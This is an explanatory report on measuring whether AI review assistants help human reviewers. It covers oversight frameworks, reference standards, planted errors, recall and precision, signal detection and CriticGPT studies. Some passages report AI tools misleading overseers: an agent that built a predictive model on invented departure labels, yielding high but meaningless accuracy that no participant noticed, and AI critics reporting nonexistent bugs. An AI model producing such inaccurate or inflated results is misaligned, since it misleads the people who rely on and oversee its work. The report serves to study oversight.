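# How to measure whether AI review assistants help human reviewers

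## What review assistants do and what an evaluation target is

A review assistant is an AI tool that helps a person check something while the person keeps the final decision. Such tools exist for court filings, medical scans, computer code, scientific papers and factual claims. The task is much the same in each field. A reviewer examines an item against a standard, then accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for correction. The tool's benefit is harder to measure because the person and the tool produce the result together.

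### Five forms of assistance

*Flagging* directs the reviewer's attention to a possible problem but leaves the judgment open, as a spelling checker does when it underlines a word. The FDA's medical-device guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes software that marks parts of an image that may show an abnormality, such as a polyp in a colon scan. A *recommendation with reasons* proposes a decision and gives reasons for it, such as "reject" beside an expense claim, with a note that the receipt is missing. *Retrieving evidence* means finding the material a decision depends on. The fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave human raters search results and verified quotes from websites. *Summarising* replaces a long text with a short one. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which condenses a Teams meeting into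 a list of action items. *Ranking* changes the order of work, as when the hospital triage software described in RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* moves the most severe cases to the front of the queue.

Real tools mix these forms, and users often want several at once. Peer reviewers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) wanted a summary of the paper, a map of related work, and a warning to the chairs when a low score came with a very short review. The differences matter for measurement because each form fails in its own way. For example, a summary can omit the most important clause, and a ranking tool can rank the worst case last. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries.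 Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither time nor quality.

How much evidence a tool needs also depends on the consequences of its task. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for systematic reviews of research, fairly readily accepts tools that only assist, but for tools that adjudicate, it requires evidence of their performance against a human reference standard. It treats text generated by a tool only as a draft.

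### One case from filing to judgment

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the plaintiff by default. In debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff must find any defects in the claims. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for this work and tested it with law students.

Suppose a company that buys old debts files a claim, and the file is about 55 pages long. Among other things, the complaint must give the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the company must have filed within four years of it. The software converts the pages to text and retrieves the four or ten that look most relevant to a requirement. A language model picks out quotes and tables, and the software discards any it cannot find in the original file. After this check,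 the model writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation and links to the quotes.

In one example, the reviewer sees "Satisfied" next to a sentence from page 2 of the complaint that dates the last payment to December 4, 2022. The quote is genuine, but it shows only that the company claimed this date, so the reviewer still has to check whether the declaration supports it. The reviewer opens the cited pages and records an answer, and the judge then grants, reduces or refuses the judgment. A judgment may lead to deductions from the debtor's wages.

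| Step | Where the time goes | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | None of the reviewer's time yet | The claim may contain the defect that review exists to find |
| Tool's output | Computing, with little human work | A correct flag exposes the defect; a misread scan or an overlooked page adds a new error |
| Reviewer's check | Reading the output, opening citations, searching the file | The reviewer catches the defect, misses it, or objects to a sound claim |
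| Decision | Approving, or writing up a rejection | Any remaining defect escapes into the judgment |
| Consequences | Complaints, appeals and corrections | Some escaped errors surface; others never do |

Human reviewers currently miss many errors. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have lowered the amount, and 32% had errors that required an amendment before judgment. The researchers estimate that court attorneys spend about four minutes verifying over a dozen requirements in each case. The trained research assistants who prepared the study's answer key averaged 14.1 minutes per case.

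An assistant with citations shifts the reviewer's time from finding an answer to checking one. That saves time only if checking is quicker, and checking can become a burden. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every answer anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

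The last row of the table is the hardest to observe. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who either demanded cash bail or released people without a deposit. When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it, so later events test only some of the decisions.

### The reviewer as overseer

A reviewer who uses an assistant must both judge the document and oversee the assistant. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a general framework for such oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

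The framework separates a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. In its medical example, the task layer consists of software that highlights possible bleeding in head scans, the clinicians who read the scans with it, and the hospital's procedures. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance. One person can have roles in both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with the software and overrides its false positive is both doing the task and overseeing the software. Most users of review assistants have both roles.

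Oversight is a loop of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. For example, a radiologist notices a false positive, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. A court attorney with only four minutes may have full authority to reject a claim but not enough time to find out why it should be rejected.

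Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding senses of "effective", and each calls for a different measurement:

- *Handover*: the person takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A test would create such failures and record whether the takeover is safe.
- *Error detection*: the person recognises inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The natural measure is the share of the tool's mistakes that the person corrects.
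- *Synergy*: the person overrides wrong output and trusts right output, up to the point of complementary performance, where the two together are more accurate than either alone.

Success at error detection does not establish synergy, because a reviewer who overruled the tool every time would correct all its mistakes and gain nothing from it. The framework sets no pass marks. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what, and they applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They list the evaluation of oversight among the open problems.

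### Missed errors, false alarms and an invented office

A hypothetical office reviews 1,000 documents a month, 50 of which contain one serious error each. Without assistance, reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors and spend 20 minutes on each document, or about 333 hours a month.

The figure of 50 presupposes a *reference standard*, the best available judgment of the right answer, against which to score reviewers and tools. A *missed error* is a real error still present after the reviewer has finished; the office has 10 a month. An error that the tool overlooks and the reviewer catches is not a missed error in this sense. A *false alarm* is a flag or rejection where there is no real error. Two ratios follow:

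Recall = real errors caught ÷ all real errors = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Precision depends on the number of false alarms, which the set-up does not specify. If reviewers sent back 20 sound documents along with the 40 faulty ones, their precision would be 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Both ratios can describe either the tool's flags or the reviewers' final decisions, so anyone reporting them has to specify which.

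Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure when errors are rare. An employee who approved all 1,000 documents unread would be 95% accurate. In the court study, unaided participants were right 88% of the time on the requirement to prove who had owned the debt, but they caught only half of the defects, and only 12% of their rejections were correct. Only 6 of the 204 evaluations involved a defect, so approving everything would have been 97% accurate.

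### Why the tool's own accuracy is not enough

Suppose the office buys an assistant that flags 45 of the 50 errors, a recall of 90%. If the reviewers still catch every error they would have caught without it and accept every correct flag, they will catch between 45 and 50, depending on how many of their own catches the assistant also flagged. But the reviewers might stop reading unflagged documents and wrongly dismiss six correct flags. They would then catch 39, one fewer than without the tool, even though the assistant's recall is still 90%.

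Standard testing does not detect this difference. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles for language models across 113 papers on human decisions, from second opinion to devil's advocate, and observed that most evaluations use question-and-answer benchmarks that overlook the surrounding workflow. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), whether assistance helps depends on the tool's accuracy, how much its evidence duplicates the person's, and how the person combines the two. Under some conditions, a more capable tool makes the person and tool together less accurate. Li and Steyvers (2025) show in *Beyond Accuracy* that a less accurate tool can help more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This property is distinct from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence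 and actual accuracy.

Good output can also leave decisions unchanged. At the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, 22,977 papers each received an AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a voluntary survey in which 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. In the bail trial of Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had not seen it and about 24% when they had, but their error rate did not improve.

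An evaluation therefore needs three results on comparable cases: the reviewer alone, the tool alone, and both together. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, write the two comparisons as average gains:

Gain over the person = average of (result together − result of the person alone)

Gain over the tool = average of (result together − result of the tool alone)

Assisted reviewers can do better than unaided reviewers but worse than the tool alone. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. Assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians in all six, though in two of the X-ray settings the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. They scored lower than the model alone in all six. On a coding benchmark, people working with an AI agent did better than either alone, with pass rates of 0.67% for the agent alone,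 18.89% for people alone and 31.11% for both together. Without the tool-alone results, assistance would have looked successful in both fields, and it would not have been clear that the clinicians' involvement was lowering the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names the possible outcomes. In the invented office, reviewers catch 40 errors alone and the tool flags 45. A joint result of 38 would be *impairment*. A result of 43 would be *augmentation*, because the reviewers improve, but on recall alone it would also favour *automation*, meaning using the tool without the reviewers. Only a result above 45 would be *complementarity*. Even where the law requires a human decision, the tool-alone figure is useful because it shows how much of the tool's ability the reviewers fail to use.

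### The four parts of an evaluation target

An *evaluation target* specifies the quantity to measure, the cases and reviewers it covers, what it is compared with, and the value that counts as a pass. The FDA guidance on flagging software is a good model because it recommends setting all four in the study protocol before testing starts. The quantity is an endpoint such as the share of diseased patients whom readers correctly identify. The cases should represent the software's intended patients, and the readers should represent its intended users. The comparison is usually with clinicians interpreting cases without the software, and testing the software alone is a separate exercise. The protocol also states the criteria for success.

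The office's target might be for its regular reviewers, working with the assistant on an ordinary month's documents, to reach a recall at least 10 percentage points above their unaided 80%. They would have to find at least 45 of the 50 errors. If the target didn't specify ordinary documents and regular reviewers, a supplier could pass by using easy files and hand-picked experts. Without the unaided figure, nobody could tell whether 90% was an improvement. If the office chose the 10-point margin after seeing the results, almost any tool could pass.

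Khosravi and Huo set a required margin for each of their two comparisons, and keep the joint workflow only if it meets both. Here, a second margin would apply to the comparison with the assistant alone, because at 45 errors the reviewers and the assistant together would only match what the assistant flags by itself. Reviewers who sent back all 1,000 documents would catch every error and meet the target, so the office also needs a limit on false alarms and another on the hours the work may take.

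## Deciding what counts as an error

The invented office knew that 50 of its 1,000 documents contained a serious error. A real office has to establish that number, and any mistake in it distorts every later figure for recall and precision. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows how much a few wrong labels can distort results. The benchmark gives a language model a specification and one computer-chip design written in code, and the model judges whether the design is correct. The labels came from simulations. In six of the 120 pairs of correct and "buggy" designs, the buggy one worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs produced half of all the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

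### Building a reference standard

A reference standard starts with written criteria. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) graded data-analysis notebooks on eight items, using a rubric that describes what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. The rubric also defines when an item does not apply, and graders who hesitate between two scores must give the lower one. The invented office would need similar rules, such as one on whether a rounding difference counts as a wrong total.

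At least two people then apply the criteria to the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor guide when errors are rare, because two people who pass almost everything will agree almost always. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators read the office's 1,000 documents and each marks 50 as faulty. Both mark the same 30, each marks another 20 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 930.

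Observed agreement = (30 + 930) ÷ 1,000 = 96%

Chance agreement = (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 90.5%

Kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58

Despite the 96% agreement, the annotators disagree about 40 of the 70 documents that either of them marked. Similar raw agreement can mean much more when the two answers are closer to equally common. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared a human annotator with a panel of AI judges on 132 decisions about whether a review had detected a particular error. The annotator and the panel agreed on 127 decisions, or 96.2%. The panel answered "detected" in 34.8% of cases and the annotator in 31.1%, so chance agreement was only about 56%, and kappa was 0.91.

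On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much of a task each participant had delegated to AI. They chose the same level only half the time but never differed by more than one level, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.65.

These statistics mean little if the annotators influence each other. For the notebook grades, an AI model proposed the scores, and two experts each checked the scores for half the notebooks. They changed 15 of 160 scores, which is 91% agreement. Their review is a useful check on the model, but they could see its scores and reasons, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between people working separately.

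Whoever settles the disagreements should not know whether a case came from an assisted or an unaided reviewer, since a person who expects the tool to help may read an ambiguous answer generously. The annotator in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues knew neither the AI panel's verdict nor which system had written the review. The annotator and the panel disagreed five times, and each time the panel had credited a detection that the annotator rejected. The check covered one paper and one annotator, so it cannot show who was right.

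The office should credit a catch only when the reviewer identifies the actual error. Otherwise, a reviewer who objects to nearly everything will get credit for most errors by accident. Mahmud had AI judges examine the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, without telling them which model had written each one, and a person checked every explanation they marked as citing a non-existent defect. Across all models, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%.

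An evaluation should also test its scoring method. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found that hand-scoring of an AI code reviewer had counted six claims in four empty outputs. Kwon rebuilt the method and tested it on claims already known to be real or fabricated. It rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of the 12 real ones.

### Grading severity

A count that gives a misspelling the same weight as a forged signature is a poor measure of whether review prevents harm. One solution is to grade errors by their consequences. The court study did this by separating defects that should have blocked a judgment from those that only required an amendment. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) graded errors in scientific papers by their distance from the main claim. An AI model mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. An error in a main claim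 had distance 0, and one in a supporting detail might be five or six links away.

Teo and colleagues found that the review systems they tested caught fewer errors as the distance grew, and they take this as support for the scale. But a detection rate measures how easy an error is to find, not how much harm it does. Zubeldia and colleagues used three levels, "subtle", "clear" and "blatant". For general errors in machine-learning papers, AI reviewers caught 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are trivial but easy to spot, while the clear ones included a method that contradicted the results. An office should record harm and difficulty separately, because otherwise a tool could score well by finding typos.

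### Past decisions as the answer key

An archive of past decisions is a convenient but flawed reference standard, because it contains the oversights that the tool is supposed to prevent. Many of the judgments in the court study had been granted despite defects. If those approvals were treated as correct, flagging such a defect would count as a false alarm, and repeating the oversight would count as a success.

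Researchers have often scored AI peer reviews by how closely they resemble human ones. Teo and colleagues object that this measures how well a tool could replace reviewers, when the aim is to help them find errors. Their system focused on whether a paper's claims were valid, while human reviewers' criticisms tended to be about clarity and novelty. A score based on resemblance would penalize the system for that difference, even where the difference was useful.

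Records of discovered errors are better, but they are often vague. Teo and colleagues also tested their system on papers that the authors had withdrawn, using the withdrawal notes as the answer key. One note mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system's review had questioned the proof of Lemma 9, but the AI judge did not accept this as an exact match. Overall, the system found 16% of the errors when the judge required an exact match and 26% when a similar concern was enough.

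### When experts disagree

Some cases have no agreed answer. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) discusses about 5,000 expert comparisons of chatbot answers. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and the paper notes that agreement in medicine is often no better.

When experts disagree about a case, evaluators usually take a majority vote, which gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous verdict. If experts divide 60–40 on a case, another equally qualified expert has only a 60% chance of matching the majority label. At 50–50, that expert does no better than chance. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that, where the labels are uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A finding that an AI tool "matches doctors" on such cases is therefore nearly uninformative,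 and evaluators should report how certain the labels are.

One alternative is to keep an "unclear" class for documents that experts cannot agree about. Suppose the office has ten of these as well as the 50 clear errors, and the reviewers reject four of the ten and 40 of the 50. Recall is 80% without the disputed documents and 44 ÷ 60, or 73%, if all ten count as errors. Reporting both figures shows how much recall depends on the disputed documents, whereas dropping them without saying so would make the test easier. The class should hold only real disagreements, so if two annotators differ because one overlooked a page, the adjudicator should correct the mistake.

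Another option is to score a tool against the spread of expert answers. If 60% of experts call a clause defective, a tool that puts the probability of a defect at 60% scores better than one that puts it at 90%.

| Squared error (lower is better) | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the majority label, 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Against the experts' spread, 0.6 | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 |

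Scoring against the majority label rewards a tool for ignoring disagreement among annotators. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) instead scored an AI judge on how well it predicted the way people's answers would divide on pairs of sentences. The judge's error was three times what the limited number of annotators could explain, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

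Scoring against a spread of labels requires many labels per case, and experts are expensive. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes a cheaper procedure in which several language models vote, the majority label is reported with the spread of votes, and people decide the highly uncertain cases. The procedure gives more weight to models that usually agree with the majority. This is risky if the models tend to miss the same errors, because the one model that catches such an error will then count for less.

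### Planted errors and AI peer reviewers

To calculate recall, an evaluator has to know about every error, including those nobody has noticed. Planting errors solves this problem by giving the evaluator a list of what was inserted and where. It also makes scoring more consistent. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI judges, whose verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a record of the planted error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide without one whether a flag was a false alarm.

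For a benchmark published in November 2026, Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They also kept one unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms. An AI model proposed each edit, and software accepted it only if it changed a single passage and the paper still compiled. Nearly every altered copy contained four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, for a total of 357.

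They ran 12 review systems, including Skepthical, which they had built to look up cited papers and check calculations with code. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% when given Skepthical's operating instructions as one long prompt, and 68.9% with a shorter prompt, which is too close to Skepthical's score to tell which system is better. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught the most errors, 81.1%. Two small models built for paper review caught less than 3% in either field. Skepthical's clearest advantage was on citation errors in astrophysics. It caught 46.7% of them because it always opened the cited papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

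For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on the unaltered copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified those flags, and no person checked the results.

In another benchmark from November, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no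 system flagged either omission.

Litvak's benchmark measures recall but not precision. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had flaws of their own. An AI judge matched comments to errors. Litvak spot-checked the matches and warns against reading anything into small differences between systems.

Both benchmarks test the tools alone, without human reviewers.

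### Planted errors and natural errors

A tool may do better on planted errors than on those that occur naturally. Mahmud offers the cleanest comparison, using 42 chip designs that each had a planted bug and a real one from code written by a language model. Twelve models reviewed the designs, missing the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Their false alarms on the correct designs hardly changed. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to catch because they sit in code that was generated to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

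Teo and colleagues found a wider gap. Their system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in main claims, compared with the 16% or 26% in withdrawn papers. The type of error explains only part of this difference, because the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers, and the notes were vague.

Planted errors can look natural. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty AI-written programs for human work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. But even when each error is convincing, the mix of errors can be unrealistic. In the Java study, the AI's errors were mostly tidy mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while real students'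 errors were more varied.

The mixture matters because recall differs between types of error:

Recall on natural errors = sum over all types of (share of natural errors × recall for that type)

Suppose a tool catches 90% of wrong totals and 20% of missing attachments. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 55%. If four-fifths of the office's real errors are missing attachments, recall on those errors is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 20%), or 34%. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and says that nobody knows how common each type is in published papers. An office can find out for its own documents by having annotators examine a random sample in full. It can then plant enough errors of each type to measure recall, and weight each type's result by its share of the errors in the sample.

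### Flaws in the text and flaws in the evidence

People also miss some types of error far more than others. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported a study of 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one large technology company. Participants had half an hour, without AI help, to edit a plan for analysing how employees used Microsoft's Copilot and then critique a notebook containing the analysis. The researchers had planted eight flaws. Five were visible in the text of both documents. The other three were only in the notebook, and finding them meant checking a statement or chart against the code or the results.

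| Planted flaw | Caught in either document (of 20) | Caught in the notebook (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible in the text** | | |
| Leaves out people who never used Copilot | 14 | 5 |
| Uses only one measure of adoption | 12 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not seniority | 12 | 9 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Shows correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
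| **Requires a check against the evidence** | | |
| Chart scale exaggerates near-zero values | 3 | 3 |
| Code does not do what the text describes | 0 | 0 |
| Text never reports that the correlations were near zero | 0 | 0 |

Participants caught 51% of the flaws in the text and 5% of those that required a check. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had two chances to notice a flaw that appeared in both documents. In the notebook alone they caught 28% of the text flaws, more than five times the rate for flaws that required a check. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 participants and one grader, but the gap is large.

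The same weakness appeared with an error the researchers had not inserted by hand. Earlier in the session, participants had used an AI agent to build a model to predict which employees would leave. The data did not record departures, so the agent tended to invent them from the same variables it then used to predict them, which made the model's accuracy high but meaningless. Of 15 notebooks with a working model, 11 had this flaw, and none of those 11 participants noticed it.

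Data science experts scored 51% on average on questions about their own finished work, against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Participants who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), although their notebooks were no better. A reviewer's confidence therefore can't replace a reference standard. An office that plants errors should include some that only appear when the reviewer opens an attachment or repeats a calculation, or it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

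### Several errors in one document

Planting ten errors in one document takes less work than planting one error in each of ten documents, but it gives less information. Errors in the same document share a subject, a writing style and a reviewer, who may be tired that day. Finding some errors can also change how the reviewer looks for the rest. After finding three, a reviewer may read more closely, or may reject the document and stop.

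Kwon's study shows the effect of ignoring such links. It ran each version of an AI reviewer three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. A standard test that treats the runs as independent puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But repeated runs on the same code tended to give the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of four versions and eight pieces of code, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it.

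The better version won on five of the eight pieces of code, tied on three and lost on none. If the versions were equally good, the probability that all five untied pieces would favour the same version is 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the threshold. A sixth win would have lowered it to 0.031. More runs on the same eight pieces would have added little.

It is less clear how strongly errors within a document affect each other. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether a blatant error distracted AI reviewers from its neighbours. The reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst neighbouring error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, which showed no measurable effect. But every altered copy contained several errors, so the study could not test whether the presence of other errors matters at all, and human reviewers may behave differently. Zubeldia and colleagues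 still treated the paper as the unit when they calculated their margins of error. The office should do the same with its documents and, where practical, plant only one error in each.

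## Measuring the errors that assisted reviewers catch and miss

Once the office knows which documents are faulty, it can sort every decision into one of four groups: faulty documents rejected, faulty documents passed, sound documents rejected, and sound documents passed. Accuracy counts both kinds of correct decision together, so a tool that helps reviewers catch more errors can score the same as one that only stops them from rejecting sound documents.

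### Precision when errors are rare

If the office's tool flags 80% of faulty documents and 10% of sound ones, it will flag 40 of the 50 faulty documents and 95 of the 950 sound ones.

Precision = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) = 30%

Seven in ten flags are false alarms because sound documents outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. The same tool would look very different on another mix of documents:

| Share of 1,000 documents that are faulty | True flags | False flags | Precision |
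|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A supplier who tests on a half-faulty sample can truthfully report a precision of 89% for a tool that will manage 30% in the office. To predict precision in use, the office needs its own error rate:

Precision = (recall × error rate) ÷ [recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)]

The *false-alarm rate* here is the share of sound documents that the tool flags, 10% in this example.

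Accuracy, by contrast, makes the tool look less useful than it is. The tool is right about 895 of the 1,000 documents, or 89.5%, which is worse than approving everything unread. But its flags still help reviewers find faulty documents, because a flagged document has a 30% chance of being faulty, compared with about 1% for an unflagged one.

### Seeing better or rejecting more

A reviewer who catches more errors with a tool may be better at telling faulty documents from sound ones, or may just be rejecting more documents of both kinds. *Signal detection theory* separates these two effects. It assumes that each document produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that faulty documents tend to produce more. The levels for sound and faulty documents form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer rejects any document whose level is above a threshold.

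*Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *decision threshold* (c) is the point at which the reviewer starts rejecting. It is zero midway between the peaks and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose the office's unaided reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject 20 of the 950 sound documents, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Their d′ is 0.84 − (−2.03), or 2.87. The office then tries two tools:

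| | Errors caught | Sound documents rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40 | 20 | 97.0% | 2.87 | 0.60 |
| With tool A | 45 | 53 | 94.2% | 2.87 | 0.15 |
| With tool B | 45 | 20 | 97.5% | 3.31 | 0.38 |

Both tools raise recall to 90%, but only tool B makes reviewers better at telling the documents apart. With tool A, recall rises only because reviewers lower their threshold for flagging a document.

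Tool A could still be worth having. It yields five more catches at the price of 33 more wrong rejections, which is a good bargain if a missed error costs more than 6.6 times as much as a wrong rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for the best threshold. If each cost includes the benefit lost by not giving the right answer, the rule is:

Required strength of evidence = (sound documents ÷ faulty documents) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

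The result is the threshold for rejecting a document, expressed as how many times more likely the evidence must be in a faulty document than in a sound one. In the office, the threshold is 19 if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a sound document, and 1 if missing an error is 19 times as bad.

These measures need a correction when a test contains few errors, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of catches or false alarms and 1 to the total it is divided by. A reviewer who catches all five errors in a test then gets a recall of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%.

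Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in decision threshold that could not be seen from accuracy alone. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help generated by GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and their threshold (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. A group that could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the unaided threshold but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The participants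 were lay people solving word puzzles, and the lack of a significant difference in accuracy does not prove that accuracy was equal.

### Finding more errors and inventing them

A tool also has a threshold, which its developers can adjust. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early OpenAI study of AI code review, explored the effects of doing so. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code written by ChatGPT. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. It also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs more often than the reviewers did.

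The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug and the more likely it was to include a false one. The researchers controlled this trade with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

Score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which reported more real problems and more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

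Reviewers also received CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's unedited critiques and contained fewer invented problems, but overall preference ratings did not favor them over the unedited ones. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the edited critique to an unaided reviewer's in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critique to an unaided reviewer's in 62.8%.

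OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs that the AI critiques had invented. The critiques also gave no significant help on hard competition problems, where reviewers had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two programs was correct.

In the study, when CriticGPT flagged a possible problem in an answer that a first reviewer had called "flawless", a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious problem. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The difference doesn't measure how much the critiques improved reviewers' recall, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a check without that selection.

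When OpenAI later put a code reviewer into everyday use, it chose to give up some recall for precision, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of showing a flag as:

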